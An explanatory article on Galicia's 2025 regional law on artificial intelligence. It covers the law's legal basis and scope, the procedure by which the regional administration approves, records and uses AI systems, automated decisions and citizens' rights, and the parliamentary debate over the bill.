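# Galicia's 2025 law on artificial intelligence (Law 2/2025)

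## Where the law came from and what a region may regulate

Galicia, in north-west Spain, is one of the country's seventeen autonomous communities, each with its own parliament, government and statute of autonomy. Alfonso Rueda, president of the Galician government (the Xunta), signed Law 2/2025, for the development and promotion of artificial intelligence in Galicia, on 2 April 2025. The regional gazette published it two days later, and it took effect twenty days after publication.

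The first 53 of the law's 72 articles govern how the regional administration designs, buys and uses AI systems. The other 19 promote AI in the Galician economy through start-up programmes, an investment fund, tax relief, training and access to the region's supercomputing centre. ESMARTCITY (2025), a Spanish trade site, headlined its summary with safe use in the public and private sectors. The law does less about private use than that headline suggests, because a Spanish region has limited power to regulate it.

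### From a strategy to a statute

BOE's *Ley 2/2025, de 2 de abril* (2025), the Spanish state gazette's edition of the law, opens with a long preamble on the law's origins. On 10 June 2021 the Xunta's cabinet approved an AI strategy running to 2030, backed by more than €330 million of regional public money. The Xunta expected the strategy to generate about €472 million of wealth over that period, but the preamble does not show how this forecast was calculated.

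Parliament became involved a year later, in June 2022, when it signed an institutional declaration in favour of ethical, human-centred AI. The declaration had no legal force. In April 2023 it asked the Xunta to have the regional administration work within the framework of the coming EU regulation before that regulation took effect, and to draft the rules the administration would need to use AI.

In March 2023 a group of experts from Galician universities presented a study of the ethical and legal framework for AI in the region. They concluded that member states and autonomous communities could reinforce the aims of the EU regulation, even before it was in place. They based this on powers Galicia already had. Because the region organises its own administration, it can lay down principles for the AI which that administration uses. It can also set general specifications for the AI it buys, under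 its power to develop the rules on public contracts, and make the economic aid it grants conditional on ethical standards.

The experts suggested amending the 2019 law on digital administration and, if need be, the 1997 law on local government. The Xunta accepted most of their reasoning but chose a separate AI bill instead, arguing that one coherent text would be clearer. The bill appeared in the parliamentary bulletin on 12 December 2024, and Parliament passed it less than four months later.

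Galicia also had a local reason to want such a law. In August 2023 the Spanish government had created AESIA, the national agency for the supervision of AI, and based it in the Galician city of A Coruña. The preamble lists this among the opportunities the law was meant to take up.

### Three layers of law

The top layer of law is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which applies directly in every member state. It is based on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national rules so that the single market works. The Act therefore treats AI systems largely as products. It places duties on the provider, who develops a system and places it on the market or puts it into service, and on the deployer, who uses it under their own authority. The Xunta can be a provider or a deployer.

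How strict those duties are depends on risk. The Act bans a few practices outright, such as social scoring. Among permitted systems, the strictest duties apply to high-risk ones, which include software that ranks job applicants or helps decide who gets a public benefit, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. Chatbots and synthetic image generators are mostly subject to disclosure requirements, and the many remaining systems have very few obligations. General-purpose models, which can be used in many different applications, have their own rules.

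The EU's AI Act fits public administration awkwardly. In *O despregamento da intelixencia artificial nas comunidades autónomas*, a legal study of the Galician law, Tahirí Moreno (2025) argues that the Act is essentially market law and offers no solutions to the particular problems of AI in government. The Galician principles, by contrast, bind the administration at every level of risk. For example, Article 86 of the AI Act gives a right to an explanation only for certain high-risk systems, while Article 23 of the Galician law extends it to every system the regional public sector uses. Tahirí Moreno warns that some software may escape the Galician law because the legislators copied the Act's definition of an AI system, which he considers narrow. For high-risk systems, the legislators said they did not intend to add to the EU's requirements.

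Spanish law forms the middle layer. The Constitution reserves to the State the basic rules on how all public administrations operate, and two general statutes from 2015 contain most of them. The more relevant one here is Law 40/2015, whose Article 41 defines an automated administrative act as one that an administration carries out wholly by electronic means, within a procedure, with no public employee directly involved. Before an administration may issue such acts, it must name the body responsible for the system's specifications, programming, maintenance, supervision and quality control, and the body that answers for the act if someone challenges it. Article 41 applies whether or not the system uses AI, so it covers a simple program that checks a date and issues a certificate as well as a neural network. Galicia's law repeats the definition and builds on it.

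Another State statute, Law 15/2022 on equal treatment, does mention algorithms, but it only requires administrations to favour mechanisms that counter bias and promote transparency and accountability, where technically feasible.

Galicia's remaining powers come from its Statute of Autonomy. Article 27 lets the region organise its own institutions and set the administrative procedures that follow from that organisation. Article 28 lets it develop and carry out State legislation on the administration's legal regime, civil servants and contracts. The preamble bases the promotional measures on the region's powers over economic development, without citing an article.

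Tahirí Moreno identifies one provision, Article 15, that comes close to exceeding these powers. It requires the administration to compensate for all damage caused by its AI systems, though the administration can claim against the supplier. In his view, making the Xunta pay when the fault lies entirely with a contractor who ignored the contract would create a new ground of public liability, and designing the liability system is the State's responsibility. The Constitutional Court lets regions add cases for compensation only if they respect the basic State rules. He thinks the article stays within the region's powers because it refers back to those rules, so it probably gives an injured person less than its wording suggests.

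### Whom the law reaches

Article 3 applies the law to the regional public sector, which consists of the general administration, including its ministries, and dependent bodies such as agencies and public companies. The law also applies to citizens and AI operators, but only in their dealings with that public sector. Systems that the administration develops and uses purely for scientific research are exempt. Article 37 describes Galician universities as partners with whom the administration should share experience, which suggests that the legislators also saw them as outside the public sector. A December 2025 amendment reworded Article 1, but Article 3 is unchanged in the consolidated text on Lex.gal, an online collection of Galician legislation.

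The law does not cover what a private company does with AI on its own account. A bank in Vigo that uses AI to score loan applicants is subject to the AI Act, data protection law and financial regulation, but has no obligations under Law 2/2025 unless it is dealing with the regional administration. The preamble cites official statistics showing that 10.2% of Galician firms with ten or more workers use AI. The law encourages the rest to adopt it, but sets no general rules for either group. It could hardly do so, because regional conditions on the sale or private use of AI products would disrupt a harmonised EU market, and none of the powers cited in the preamble would support them.

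The Xunta can still influence AI indirectly. Article 68 requires its technology agency to draft model contract clauses, graded by risk, so that companies selling AI to the region keep logs, allow human supervision and do not use the data for other purposes. Article 62 ties regional research funding to good practice in the responsible use of AI. The 2023 experts wanted ethical conditions on the promotion of AI in general, but the articles on start-ups, the investment fund and tax relief contain none.

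The law applies to town councils almost as little as it does to companies. It covers other administrations only where it expressly provides for this, only in their relations with the regional public sector, and with full respect for their own powers. The provisions that cover them offer help. The Xunta may share AI systems it owns (Article 38), assist a council with the technical side of a purchase, or buy jointly with it (Article 68). No article requires a council to put an AI system through the regional approval procedure or enter it in the regional inventory.

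The omission of local government looks deliberate. The experts thought that Galicia could also regulate AI there, under its powers over local administration in Article 27.2 of the Statute, but the law's preamble invokes paragraphs 1 and 5 of that article, not paragraph 2. As a result, the new Galician rights cover someone applying to a regional ministry that uses AI to sort applications, but not someone applying to a town hall that does the same.

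### The position at the end of 2026

The EU has amended the AI Act since Galicia passed its law. The amending regulation, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 or the "Digital Omnibus on AI", took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It mainly delays existing duties. Those for standalone high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The delay is meant to give more time to the EU's standards bodies, which have not yet published the technical standards that providers are supposed to follow.

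Other parts of the Act are already in effect. The original bans have applied since February 2025, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus adds new prohibited categories. Providers and deployers, including a Galician ministry that uses AI, must also take measures to support AI literacy among their staff. But if the ministry uses AI to assess benefit claims, the EU's high-risk duties will not bind it for another year. Although Article 5 of the Galician law refers high-risk systems to the AI Act's requirements, the natural reading is that this reference includes the Act's timetable. Until the EU duties apply, the Galician principles and rights, which do not depend on that timetable, are the more demanding AI rules for such a system.

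Spain still has no AI governance statute. The government sent parliament an organic bill on the good use and governance of AI, and ElHuffPost's *Así es la ley con la que el Gobierno quiere regular* (2026) reported the publication of its full text in June 2026. A royal decree then dissolved parliament in October and called an early election for 29 November, as LegalToday's *El BOE publica el Real Decreto de disolución de las Cortes* (2026) reported. Caballero (2026), in *Presupuestos, asilo o Estatuto Marco sanitario*, counted the AI rules among the measures that would lapse with the dissolution, which means the new parliament would have to start again.

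El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026) says AESIA has had full power to impose fines of up to €35 million since August 2025. But Data Protection Report dates the enforcement powers of market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police AI systems, to 2 August 2026. The earlier date probably refers to the EU AI Act's provisions on penalties, which started to apply a year before the powers needed to investigate.

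Article 99 of the AI Act lets each member state decide to what extent its public authorities can be fined. The Spanish bill lapsed before this was settled, so AESIA may not be able to fine the Xunta. Even with that power, the agency could for now enforce only the parts of the Act that already apply, which do not include the high-risk duties. AESIA does not enforce the Galician law either. Its role under that law is to exchange knowledge and experience with the regional administration. The Xunta's own officials and the courts handle breaches of purely Galician duties.

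### First in what sense?

The Xunta presented Law 2/2025 as the first regional AI law in Europe. Others have called it the first in Spain, and Tahirí Moreno calls it only "pioneering". Another Spanish region has a competing claim to be first.

On 8 March 2023, two years before the Galician law, the government of Extremadura issued a decree-law of urgent measures to promote AI. A decree-law has the force of statute. A government can adopt one when the need is urgent, but parliament must then ratify it, which Extremadura's assembly did within the month. The urgency was partly due to the electoral calendar. According to the preamble in BOE's *Decreto-ley 2/2023, de 8 de marzo* (2023), the assembly was close to dissolution and an ordinary bill would not have passed in time.

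It has twelve articles to Galicia's 72, but a similar outline. It applies to the regional public sector, promotes training and investment, and sets up a controlled space for testing AI systems. It also lets the administration use AI to adopt administrative acts, provided that it publicises how the system decides and meets the conditions of Article 41 of Law 40/2015. It lacks most of the Galician law's further provisions, which include project approvals, a dedicated AI office and a catalogue of citizens' rights.

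The bill's documentation available to members of the Galician Parliament, Parlamento de Galicia's *Proxecto de lei de para o desenvolvemento e impulso da intelixencia artificial* (2025), lists the Extremaduran decree-law as a precedent, along with measures from other regions. Most of these ranked below a decree-law: a strategy in Andalusia, a government agreement in Catalonia, a decree creating an observatory in Valencia and a ministerial order in Madrid. Navarre had a provision on AI in a 2019 law on cultural rights.

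On that evidence, Galicia was the first Spanish region whose parliament passed an ordinary law wholly about AI, and the first to regulate its administration's use of AI in such detail. It was not the first to legislate on AI. The claim that it was first in Europe is weaker, because the German state of Schleswig-Holstein passed an act in 2022 on its authorities' use of data-driven technology, including AI.

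## How the administration must approve, record and use AI systems

Law 2/2025 places duties on the regional administration from the first proposal of an AI system until its shutdown. The rules now in force are in the consolidated text, Lex.gal's *Lei 2/2025, do 2 de abril* (2025), which includes the December 2025 amendment.

### The principles

Articles 6 to 21 contain sixteen principles, which apply whatever a system's risk class under the AI Act. Several require the administration to explain how it uses AI. When AI has contributed to a decision, the administration must be able to give understandable reasons, covering at least the legal basis, the criteria, the data and the characteristics of the system (Article 6). It must keep every system open to review and every decision traceable (Article 7). On its transparency portal it must state which procedures use AI, with what data and what accuracy,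 and whether the output decides the case directly (Article 8). All of this must be in plain language (Article 9).

Other principles require the administration to guard against bias, secure the data, make systems accessible to everyone who has to deal with them, and ensure that they are reliable. Article 13 allows, but does not require, the administration to use AI to offer people services they have not applied for, such as a benefit they are entitled to according to official records. Articles 19 and 20 cover staff training and knowledge sharing.

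Articles 16 to 18 cover risk. Before designing or using a system, the administration must analyse its effectiveness, security and cost, as well as its organisational, social and environmental impact. The administration continues to evaluate the system once it is running, including whether it runs on renewable energy. If an analysis indicates harm that would be very hard to repair, the administration must consider giving up the system. It does not have to give it up, because Article 18 lets it weigh the possible harm against the advantages.

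Tahirí Moreno argues that many of these principles are actually specific duties that a citizen can enforce. He reads Article 7, for example, as barring the administration from using a system that nobody can audit, trace or explain. He recommends moving such duties to the operative part of the law, because a principle does not have the same legal effects as a duty or a right.

Article 21 softens every obligation the law places on the administration by requiring that it be interpreted reasonably, in light of existing technology and the available budget. A ministry could therefore argue that current technology cannot fully explain how a neural network reached its result, or that it cannot afford frequent audits. Under Article 24, however, technical or budgetary constraints never justify conditions that discriminate, directly or indirectly.

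### From proposal to working system

Suppose the regional ministry for social policy wants an AI system to process applications for a heating grant. This example is invented, but the steps come from Articles 27 and 40 to 48. Two bodies start the project together. The ministry chooses one of its units, the "functional promoter", to define the problem and the objectives. The Xunta's technology agency, Amtega, appoints a technology officer for the ministry, who judges whether AI suits the task and sets the technical specifications.

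The two write a project report, in which they must explain why the ministry needs the system and compare its benefits with its risks and with the staff and money required. They must also list the technical features, the security measures and the data for training and testing, identify any sensitive personal data, such as health records, and include the impact analysis under Article 16. The law's preamble adds a fundamental-rights impact assessment, a prior study of how a system could affect people's basic rights, but the current text of Article 41 does not list one. Article 16 leaves that assessment to the AI Act, which requires it only for certain high-risk systems.

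The report then goes to the Galician AI Office, a unit inside the technology agency. If EU law prohibits the system, the Office shelves the proposal at once. Otherwise it opens the file and has one month to propose approval. It can also return the report, noting the corrections needed, and then analyse the new version.

The head of the technology agency must decide within two months of the report reaching the agency's register. Since the Office belongs to the same agency, the two periods probably run at the same time, which would leave the head about a month after the Office's proposal. If the two months pass without a decision, the project counts as refused. This prevents a system from going ahead because nobody examined it in time, but it also lets an overloaded agency block a project without giving reasons. Article 42 leaves unclear whether the deadline is paused while the ministry corrects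 its report.

If the agency head considers a project strategic because of its risk, impact or complexity, he or she can set up a commission to study it. Its members may be officials and outside academics. The head must take the commission's findings into account but need not follow them. Tahirí Moreno expects these commissions to be useful for AI in critical infrastructure, such as water supply, and to dissolve after giving their advice.

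After approval, the technology officer designs the system with the Office's help, or the administration buys one. A purchased system must meet the same specifications as one built in-house and have any certificates the law requires. Article 45 favours innovation procurement, in which a public body pays for the development of something the market does not yet offer. Tahirí Moreno considers this justified because software already on sale will probably not fit the needs of public administration and the Xunta would find it very hard to build its own.

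The technology officer trains and validates the system, but the requesting ministry's own unit tests it and must confirm that it performs as expected before it goes live. Afterwards both keep evaluating its performance and risks, under the Office's supervision. Article 53 requires the agency to prepare a protocol for failures, based on immediate human review, quick decisions and limiting the damage.

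The procedure gives the technology agency great power. The agency appoints the technology officer and houses the Office, and its head must approve every AI project. Projects need no approval from outside the agency. The transitional provision requires the agency to identify and register systems that were already running when the law took effect, but these systems don't have to go through the approval procedure. A later upgrade could need approval, because Article 4 counts improving a system as an AI project.

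### When a machine may decide

The law distinguishes two uses of AI in official decisions. In a semi-automated act, the system produces a forecast, a recommendation or a draft, and an official decides. Under Article 12, the output has no effect as a decision until the head of the competent body validates it. In an automated act, no public employee is directly involved.

Article 12 allows automated acts where the decision needs neither a subjective assessment of the circumstances nor an interpretation of the law. Article 50 allows the administration to automate rule-bound powers, where the law fixes the outcome once the facts are known. A power can meet the test in Article 50 but fail the one in Article 12. If a rule gives a benefit to every "habitual resident", the ministry has no choice about whom to pay, so the power is rule-bound. But someone still has to interpret that term to decide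 whether a sailor who spends eight months a year at sea qualifies. Because Article 50 does not set aside the conditions in Article 12, the stricter test in Article 12 should prevail.

The administration may automate discretionary powers, which leave it a choice, only as an exception. The competent body must first approve instructions that define, in detail and without ambiguity, the ordinary cases the system will handle. The technology agency must then design a system that follows those instructions, that nobody can alter without supervision, and that gives people enough information to understand and challenge the result. Article 50 requires the design to settle all discretionary choices in advance.

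Automated acts also need a public declaration. Article 76 of Galicia's 2019 law on digital administration, in the text published by the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2019), requires the bodies in charge to issue a joint resolution naming the responsible bodies that State law requires every administration to designate. The Xunta must publish the resolution in full in the regional gazette and on its electronic office. For discretionary powers, the resolution must also include the instructions, so citizens should be able to read the rules the system applies.

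A hypothetical heating grant pays €300 to every household with an income below €12,000. An AI system reads the income from the documents that applicants upload, compares it with the threshold and issues the decision. If the documents are clear, the decision requires no judgement, so the ministry may automate the whole process.

The other grant goes to families "in serious social need". Two families with the same income may differ in their debts, their health and the help they get from relatives, so someone has to judge. The ministry can have the system rank the applications and leave the decision to the head of the competent body. Or it can issue an instruction beforehand that a family with a child, an income below €9,000 and an eviction order counts as being in serious need. The system may then approve families who meet all three conditions. It should pass the other applications to a person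 rather than reject them automatically, because a family that does not meet all three conditions may still be in serious need.

Article 12 also requires a person to validate the output and take the final decision if the output would have an effect that is irreversible or hard to reverse, or could endanger someone's life or physical or psychosocial integrity. If refusing the emergency grant would probably cause a family to lose its home, this rule should apply even if the instructions cover the case.

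Tahirí Moreno mainly criticises the title of Article 12, which contains the term "reserve of humanity". Juli Ponce Solé, the Spanish jurist who developed the concept, uses it to mean excluding AI from areas where its use would be inappropriate. Tahirí Moreno finds no such exclusion in the article, apart from the systems EU law already prohibits. Even where lives are at risk, the administration may use AI if a person validates the output and makes the final decision. He therefore considers the rule a requirement for human review.

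He thinks the conditions for automating discretionary decisions are so demanding that the administration will rarely meet them. But it can easily avoid them, because an act that the law would forbid as automated becomes lawful as semi-automated once the head of the competent body validates the output. Article 12 requires safeguards against bias on the part of the deciding body, but it does not require the official who validates the output to read the file, spend a minimum time on it or record why they agreed with the system's recommendation. An official who approves two hundred recommendations in an afternoon might satisfy the wording. The duty to give understandable reasons offers some protection, but Article 50 lets the administration base its decisions on a system's recommendations, and Tahirí Moreno reads this as permission to refer to the output for the reasons.

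### What a person can demand

Articles 23 to 26 give rights to anyone whose dealings with the regional public sector involve an AI system. The first is the right to know that they are dealing with AI, who owns the system, how it works in general terms, which categories of personal data it uses and where those data come from. They can also ask how much the system and the staff each contributed to the decision.

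They also have a right to an explanation of the particular decision, including how the system weighed the criteria and how to contest the result. Tahirí Moreno concludes that this right also covers semi-automated decisions and intermediate recommendations that help to justify the final act, but he doubts that the administration will always be able to explain a system's logic.

If a decision has legal effects or a similarly significant impact on someone, that person can require a public employee to take part in making it. Tahirí Moreno would have limited this right to unfavourable decisions. He argues that the administration might lose the efficiency for which it adopted AI if people could demand an official even when the decision is in their favour. His limit would be hard to apply to someone who receives a grant but thinks it should have been larger, and few people are likely to ask for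 an official when they are satisfied.

Article 25 adds a right to request a review on the ground that the system was technically unreliable, arbitrary or discriminatory, or breached a legal principle. The right covers both formal decisions and practical actions, such as the order in which a public service attends to people. Tahirí Moreno welcomes this because authorities have traditionally treated such actions as a matter for the employee's judgement, which nobody could check. Associations can also enforce the rights and principles collectively, which may help when an error affects many people slightly.

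An applicant is refused a heating grant because the system read the income on her document as €12,100. She can learn that AI handled her application, obtain the income figure it used, ask for an official to look at the document and seek a review if the system misread it. Articles 23 and 25 set no deadline for the administration to respond to any of these requests.

### The public inventory

Article 35 requires the administration to keep an inventory, managed by the technology agency, of every AI system it designs or uses. Each entry covers the system's whole life, including its design, so an outsider should be able to see a project before it affects anyone. High-risk systems may also need registration in a separate EU database.

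The agency must publish the identifying data from each entry on its website: that the system exists, what it is for, what it does, who is responsible for it and whom it affects. The data on operation and performance are open to consultation, but the administration can withhold them to protect the system's effectiveness, its security or intellectual property. The intellectual property exception could matter a great deal for purchased software if the supplier treats its workings as confidential.

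Article 8 narrows the gap by separately requiring the transparency portal to include information on each system's accuracy and operating parameters. This duty is also subject to the exceptions in the State and regional transparency laws. The text on Lex.gal contains no deadline for setting up the inventory or registering the older systems.

### Who oversees the systems

The Office carries out the day-to-day supervision. It helps ministries prepare their projects and is also the first to review them. It monitors the risks of systems in use and handles relations with national and international AI authorities.

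The Galician AI Council advises on policy but does not approve or inspect individual systems. It can comment on the regional AI strategy, suggest improvements, identify obstacles and answer questions from the technology agency. The head of the agency chairs it, and the other members come from the administration, the three public universities, the technology sector, employers and social organisations. The parties disputed this composition. The preamble to *Ley 5/2025, de 23 de diciembre, de medidas fiscales y administrativas* (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2025) records the addition of a representative of disability organisations. Members are unpaid, which Tahirí Moreno thinks is wrong given the time the work takes.

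The AI commissioners supervise the design and use of AI, warn of risks and receive complaints from citizens. Anyone who feels affected by a system can write to the commissioner of the body concerned before making a formal appeal, and the commissioner has two months to reply, saying whether any measures will be taken. The law gives commissioners no power to stop a system or annul a decision.

In Tahirí Moreno's view, a complaint to the commissioner does not suspend the deadline for a formal appeal. In Spain people usually have one month to lodge an administrative appeal against a written decision, so someone who waits for the commissioner's answer may lose the right to appeal. It is safer to appeal before the deadline. The body handling the appeal must then ask the commissioner for a report, and Tahirí Moreno argues that it has to take that report into account.

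The law's additional provision gives the commissioners' functions to the existing data protection officers, who monitor how public bodies handle personal data, instead of creating new posts. The choice is defensible partly because these officers have protection that few other officials have. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation forbids employers to instruct them on how to do their data protection work or to dismiss them for doing it. They also know the administration's databases, and many AI problems concern personal data.

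But those guarantees cover data protection tasks, and Article 36 does not extend them to the new ones. An officer who objects to a system's use of health records is protected, but it is less clear whether an officer is protected when warning that a system for predicting forest fires, which may use no personal data, is unreliable. The regulation also forbids giving these officers other tasks that create a conflict of interest. Supervising AI need not create one, because the commissioner does not decide what a system is for. But the same person may advise on a project's use of data, supervise its design and later report on an appeal against its results, and would then be judging their own earlier advice.

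The conflict is sharpest inside the technology agency, which approves every AI project in the administration. The agency's data protection officer is the commissioner for complaints against it, and also sits on the Council that the agency's head chairs. The agency also runs the training for all the commissioners.

Tahirí Moreno's doubts are about skills rather than independence. Article 36 requires knowledge of technology, law, ethics, security standards and automated decisions, and he thinks no public employee yet has that combination. He considers the arrangement hard to sustain in the medium term and thinks the State and the regions will probably need civil servants who work on AI full time.

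## What the parties argued and how they voted

The governing conservative party, the PPdeG, could pass the AI law without other parties' votes, and the opposition could change the bill only with its agreement. The PPdeG won 40 of the 75 seats in the Galician Parliament in 2024, according to El Cronista's *El PP consigue la mayoría absoluta en Galicia*. The BNG, a left-wing Galician nationalist party, won 25, the Socialists of the PSdeG won nine, and Democracia Ourensana, a small localist party, won one.

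### From registration to the final vote

The Xunta registered the bill on 5 December 2024, and Parliament's Bureau, which runs the chamber's business, admitted it on 11 December (Parlamento de Galicia, 2024). The PSdeG and the BNG each filed a motion to return the whole bill to the Xunta. Parliament debated and rejected both motions on 11 February 2025.

Four rapporteurs, one from each parliamentary group, then reviewed the text and 107 amendments to its articles, finishing on 6 March. The committee approved its version on 13 March. The contents list in Parlamento de Galicia (2025) shows that both opposition parties kept some of their amendments for the final debate.

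The final vote almost certainly took place on 25 March, the first day of a two-day sitting. Bills normally come first on the agenda, and the second day began at item 4, with non-legislative motions (Parlamento de Galicia, 2025). The PSdeG said in a statement on the day of the vote that it had supported the law, but it gave no tally and did not mention how the BNG or Democracia Ourensana had voted. If every PPdeG and PSdeG deputy attended and followed the party line, the law had at least 49 votes.

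### The government's case

Miguel Corgos, the regional minister for finance and public administration, presented the bill at the February debate. According to the official record (Parlamento de Galicia, 2025), he argued mainly for legal certainty, saying that the Xunta was already using AI and that people who dealt with it needed stable rules that protected their rights. He pointed to the bill's rights to information, public register, risk assessments and guarantee of human supervision in the procedures that required it.

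Later in the speech, Corgos promised that people would always have the last word. The law does not guarantee this, because Article 12 allows some decisions to be made without an official taking part.

He told deputies that the bill regulated AI as far as Galicia's powers allowed. The Xunta had worked with the European authorities to establish the limits of those powers, and it had written the bill to fit around the AI Act and the laws that Spain still had to pass. If he was right about the limits, Galicia could not have enacted part of the more ambitious law that the opposition wanted.

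Corgos also gave examples of AI at work in the administration. He said it had helped process temporary layoffs during the pandemic, and the workers received their benefits more than a month sooner. He also said a pilot project in breast-cancer screening would reduce by up to a third the lesions that could be missed in a conventional reading of the tests. He cited no study for either figure. His other examples were the Xunta's use of AI against forest fires and a system it was developing for checks under the EU's agricultural policy, which would reduce inspectors' travel.

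### The Socialists' objections

Julio Abalde, speaking for the PSdeG, accepted that Galicia could have an AI law but wanted a different one. He thought the Xunta had rushed this bill so that it could announce the first regional AI law in Europe, and that it should have started with its own AI strategy. The strategy was halfway through its term and had largely the same aims as the bill. Abalde asked how much of the strategy's budget the Xunta had spent and what had changed since 2021. He argued that Parliament needed the answers before it could judge what a new law should add.

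He also thought that much of the bill repeated the AI Act. AESIA can impose penalties for breaches of the EU rules, but the Galician bill had no penalties of its own. It promised human supervision without saying what form this would take or what would happen if an official failed to provide it. A serious breach might therefore have consequences under EU law, while a breach of the Galician rules alone would have none. Abalde returned to this in his reply, asking which body would make sure that the administration respected these lesser rights. The objection is strong because meeting it would have required regulating only the Xunta, not private companies.

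Abalde found it odd that AESIA had such a small role in the bill, given that the agency has its seat in A Coruña. He first said that the text did not mention it after the preamble. When the PPdeG's speaker pointed to Article 37, on collaboration with the agency, Abalde answered that he had read it and that it provided only for exchanging knowledge and experience. He wanted the law to give AESIA actual functions.

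He found the new offices cumbersome. He said the Galician AI Council would have more than twenty members but no defined functions, and that the membership of the strategic advisory commission, which did have functions, was undefined. An AI commissioner would need both administrative and complex technical skills, which he thought were hard to combine in one person. Data protection officers were going to do the job at first, so he asked why the law did not simply give it to them. He also wanted more detail on shared data and test environments, and a bigger role in both for Cesga, the region's supercomputing centre.

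Abalde singled out two main flaws. The first was that the bill did not recognise the rights of authors and other creators, whose work AI developers use as training material. He cited Norway, where he said the state was demanding compensation for authors in the development of a Norwegian-language model. The second, which he considered worse in a law from the Xunta, was that the bill mentioned Galician only in the general list of aims in Article 2 and would give developers and companies no tools to build AI in the language.

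### The nationalists' objections

Daniel Castro, for the BNG, read out a few lines on ethical AI and then told the chamber that a chatbot had written them on his phone in under five seconds. His party welcomed the decision to legislate, though it came a year later than the PPdeG had announced. But he called the result a law by the Xunta to regulate the Xunta itself, which was necessary but far from enough. He argued that the big technology companies are stronger than any citizen or regional government and gain from the absence of rules. In his view, a law that bound only the administration would leave people with no defence against those companies.

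Castro asked for general rules on private business, most of which a Spanish region has no power to make, and for duties on companies that take public money. The bill offered these companies subsidies and other support but required nothing in return on employment, sustainability, tax or language. He asked whether a company with no base in Galicia could qualify, and whether a company could collect its subsidy and leave soon afterwards. In his reply he suggested a milder rule, under which companies that did more for the Galician language in AI would receive more support. The region attaches conditions to its grants in many other fields, so his case for these duties is harder to dismiss on the ground that the region lacks the power to impose them.

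He thought the Council's membership showed the same bias, because the bill gave a seat to employers but none to trade unions, consumer organisations or Fegamp, the federation of Galician town councils and provinces.

He argued that any language missing from AI platforms would be weaker in a few years, and that Galician could not withstand this. He thought a subparagraph in Article 2 gave the language no protection. Like Abalde, he complained that the bill did nothing for authors. He said people were uploading two hundred AI-written books a day to Amazon when Galician publishing was already in difficulty.

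### The PPdeG's reply

Julio García Comesaña answered for the PPdeG and accused both critics of not having read the bill. He said it was not rushed, because the Xunta had shown the project to the parliamentary groups in July 2024 and the expert study behind it dated from 2023. He also said it did more than repeat EU law, because it would regulate all AI systems, whereas EU law regulated high-risk ones. His comparison simplifies the AI Act, but the rights in the Galician law do go further than the Act's. He added that Article 103 of the Constitution obliged the region to regulate how its own administration used AI.

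To show that the bill was ambitious, he pointed to a study published two weeks earlier by the European Committee of the Regions, which represents local and regional authorities in the EU. The study praised the bill as innovative and, by his count, cited it eleven times. He also pointed to Asturias, a neighbouring region with a Socialist government, which had just presented what he called exactly the same law. Neither point addresses the criticism that the bill's rights had no consequences attached. Abalde replied that he wanted the best law for Galicia whatever Asturias did.

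García Comesaña had a stronger case when he said that authors' rights did not belong in a law for the regional public sector, at least for the general protection of authors. But this did not answer Abalde's narrower question of whether the Xunta should require the AI tools it uses to respect those rights. García Comesaña also thought a law should set out the aims and instruments of subsidies and other support and leave the details to regulations, which the government can adapt more quickly.

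He considered Galician safe because Article 2 committed the region to guaranteeing its normal use in the development of AI systems and to promoting systems in Galician, and because older laws already protected people's language rights. Castro replied that the Xunta did not comply with the 1983 language law and had carried out less than a tenth of the 2004 language plan.

The speakers disagreed less on two points than the debate suggested. García Comesaña agreed with Abalde that data protection officers were the best people to act as AI commissioners, and said they would do so after suitable training. He also described a more limited guarantee of human supervision than the minister did, saying the law would provide it where the health or education ministry, for example, decided that a procedure needed it.

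Armando Ojea, the only deputy of Democracia Ourensana, gave up his turn to speak. Parliament then rejected the motions to return the bill by 36 votes to 33, with one abstention, probably his.

### What happened to the amendments

The rapporteurs' report in Parlamento de Galicia (2025) lists the proposed outcome for every amendment to the articles. The PPdeG filed 14 amendments to its own government's bill, and all passed. The opposition filed 93, and the PPdeG's rapporteur recommended rejecting 72 of them.

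| Proposed outcome, March 2025 | PPdeG | PSdeG | BNG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted as filed | 14 | 1 | 3 |
| Negotiated | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Treated as covered by the new Article 11 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Left open (membership of the Council) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Recommended for rejection | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| Total | 14 | 51 | 42 |

The report lists BNG amendment 31 both as accepted and as the basis of a negotiated change to Article 58. The table counts it once, as accepted.

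The PSdeG said that the final law included six of its amendments, one unchanged and five negotiated. The unchanged one is number 51. Four of the negotiated ones altered Articles 11, 32, 47 and 62, and the fifth must be the change to the Council in Article 30, which the rapporteurs had left open. The total also implies that the party gained no further amendments in the final debate.

The Socialists won recognition of authors' rights in Article 11, through a reference to compliance with Spanish and European rules. The rapporteurs treated nine other Socialist amendments on intellectual property as settled by that reference. The Spanish and European rules already applied to the Xunta, so the Socialists got much less than the payment for authors that Abalde had raised in February.

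The rapporteurs considered adding to the Council the head of language policy, a representative of organisations that promote Galician, and one person to represent the largest trade unions. The PSdeG confirmed the two language seats in its statement but did not mention the union seat. The BNG had filed its own amendment to the same article, so the PSdeG cannot take sole credit for the change.

The party also claimed credit for stronger provisions on high-performance computing and on sustainability, including "green algorithms" (software designed to use less energy), but did not say which articles contain them. Some of the wording on computing may have gone into the preamble, which creates no duties. The committee's version of the preamble calls Cesga a fundamental agent in AI research and innovation. Article 62, which concerns research funding, changed after negotiations with both opposition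 parties.

The BNG had six amendments adopted or under negotiation, the same number as the PSdeG. Amendments 1, 31 and 39 were on the list for acceptance, and the rapporteurs negotiated changes with the party to Article 25, on the right to a review, and to Article 62. The sixth concerned the Council. But the PPdeG wanted to reject the other 36, and the final law has no general set of duties for subsidised companies, the main subject of Castro's speech.

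### Why the Socialists voted in favour

Abalde described the PSdeG's vote as "critical support". He still thought the law could be much better, but said the party believed in constructive opposition and had got some of its main amendments into the text. In February he had named authors' rights and the Galician language as the bill's two main flaws, and by the end of March the party had won a small concession on each.

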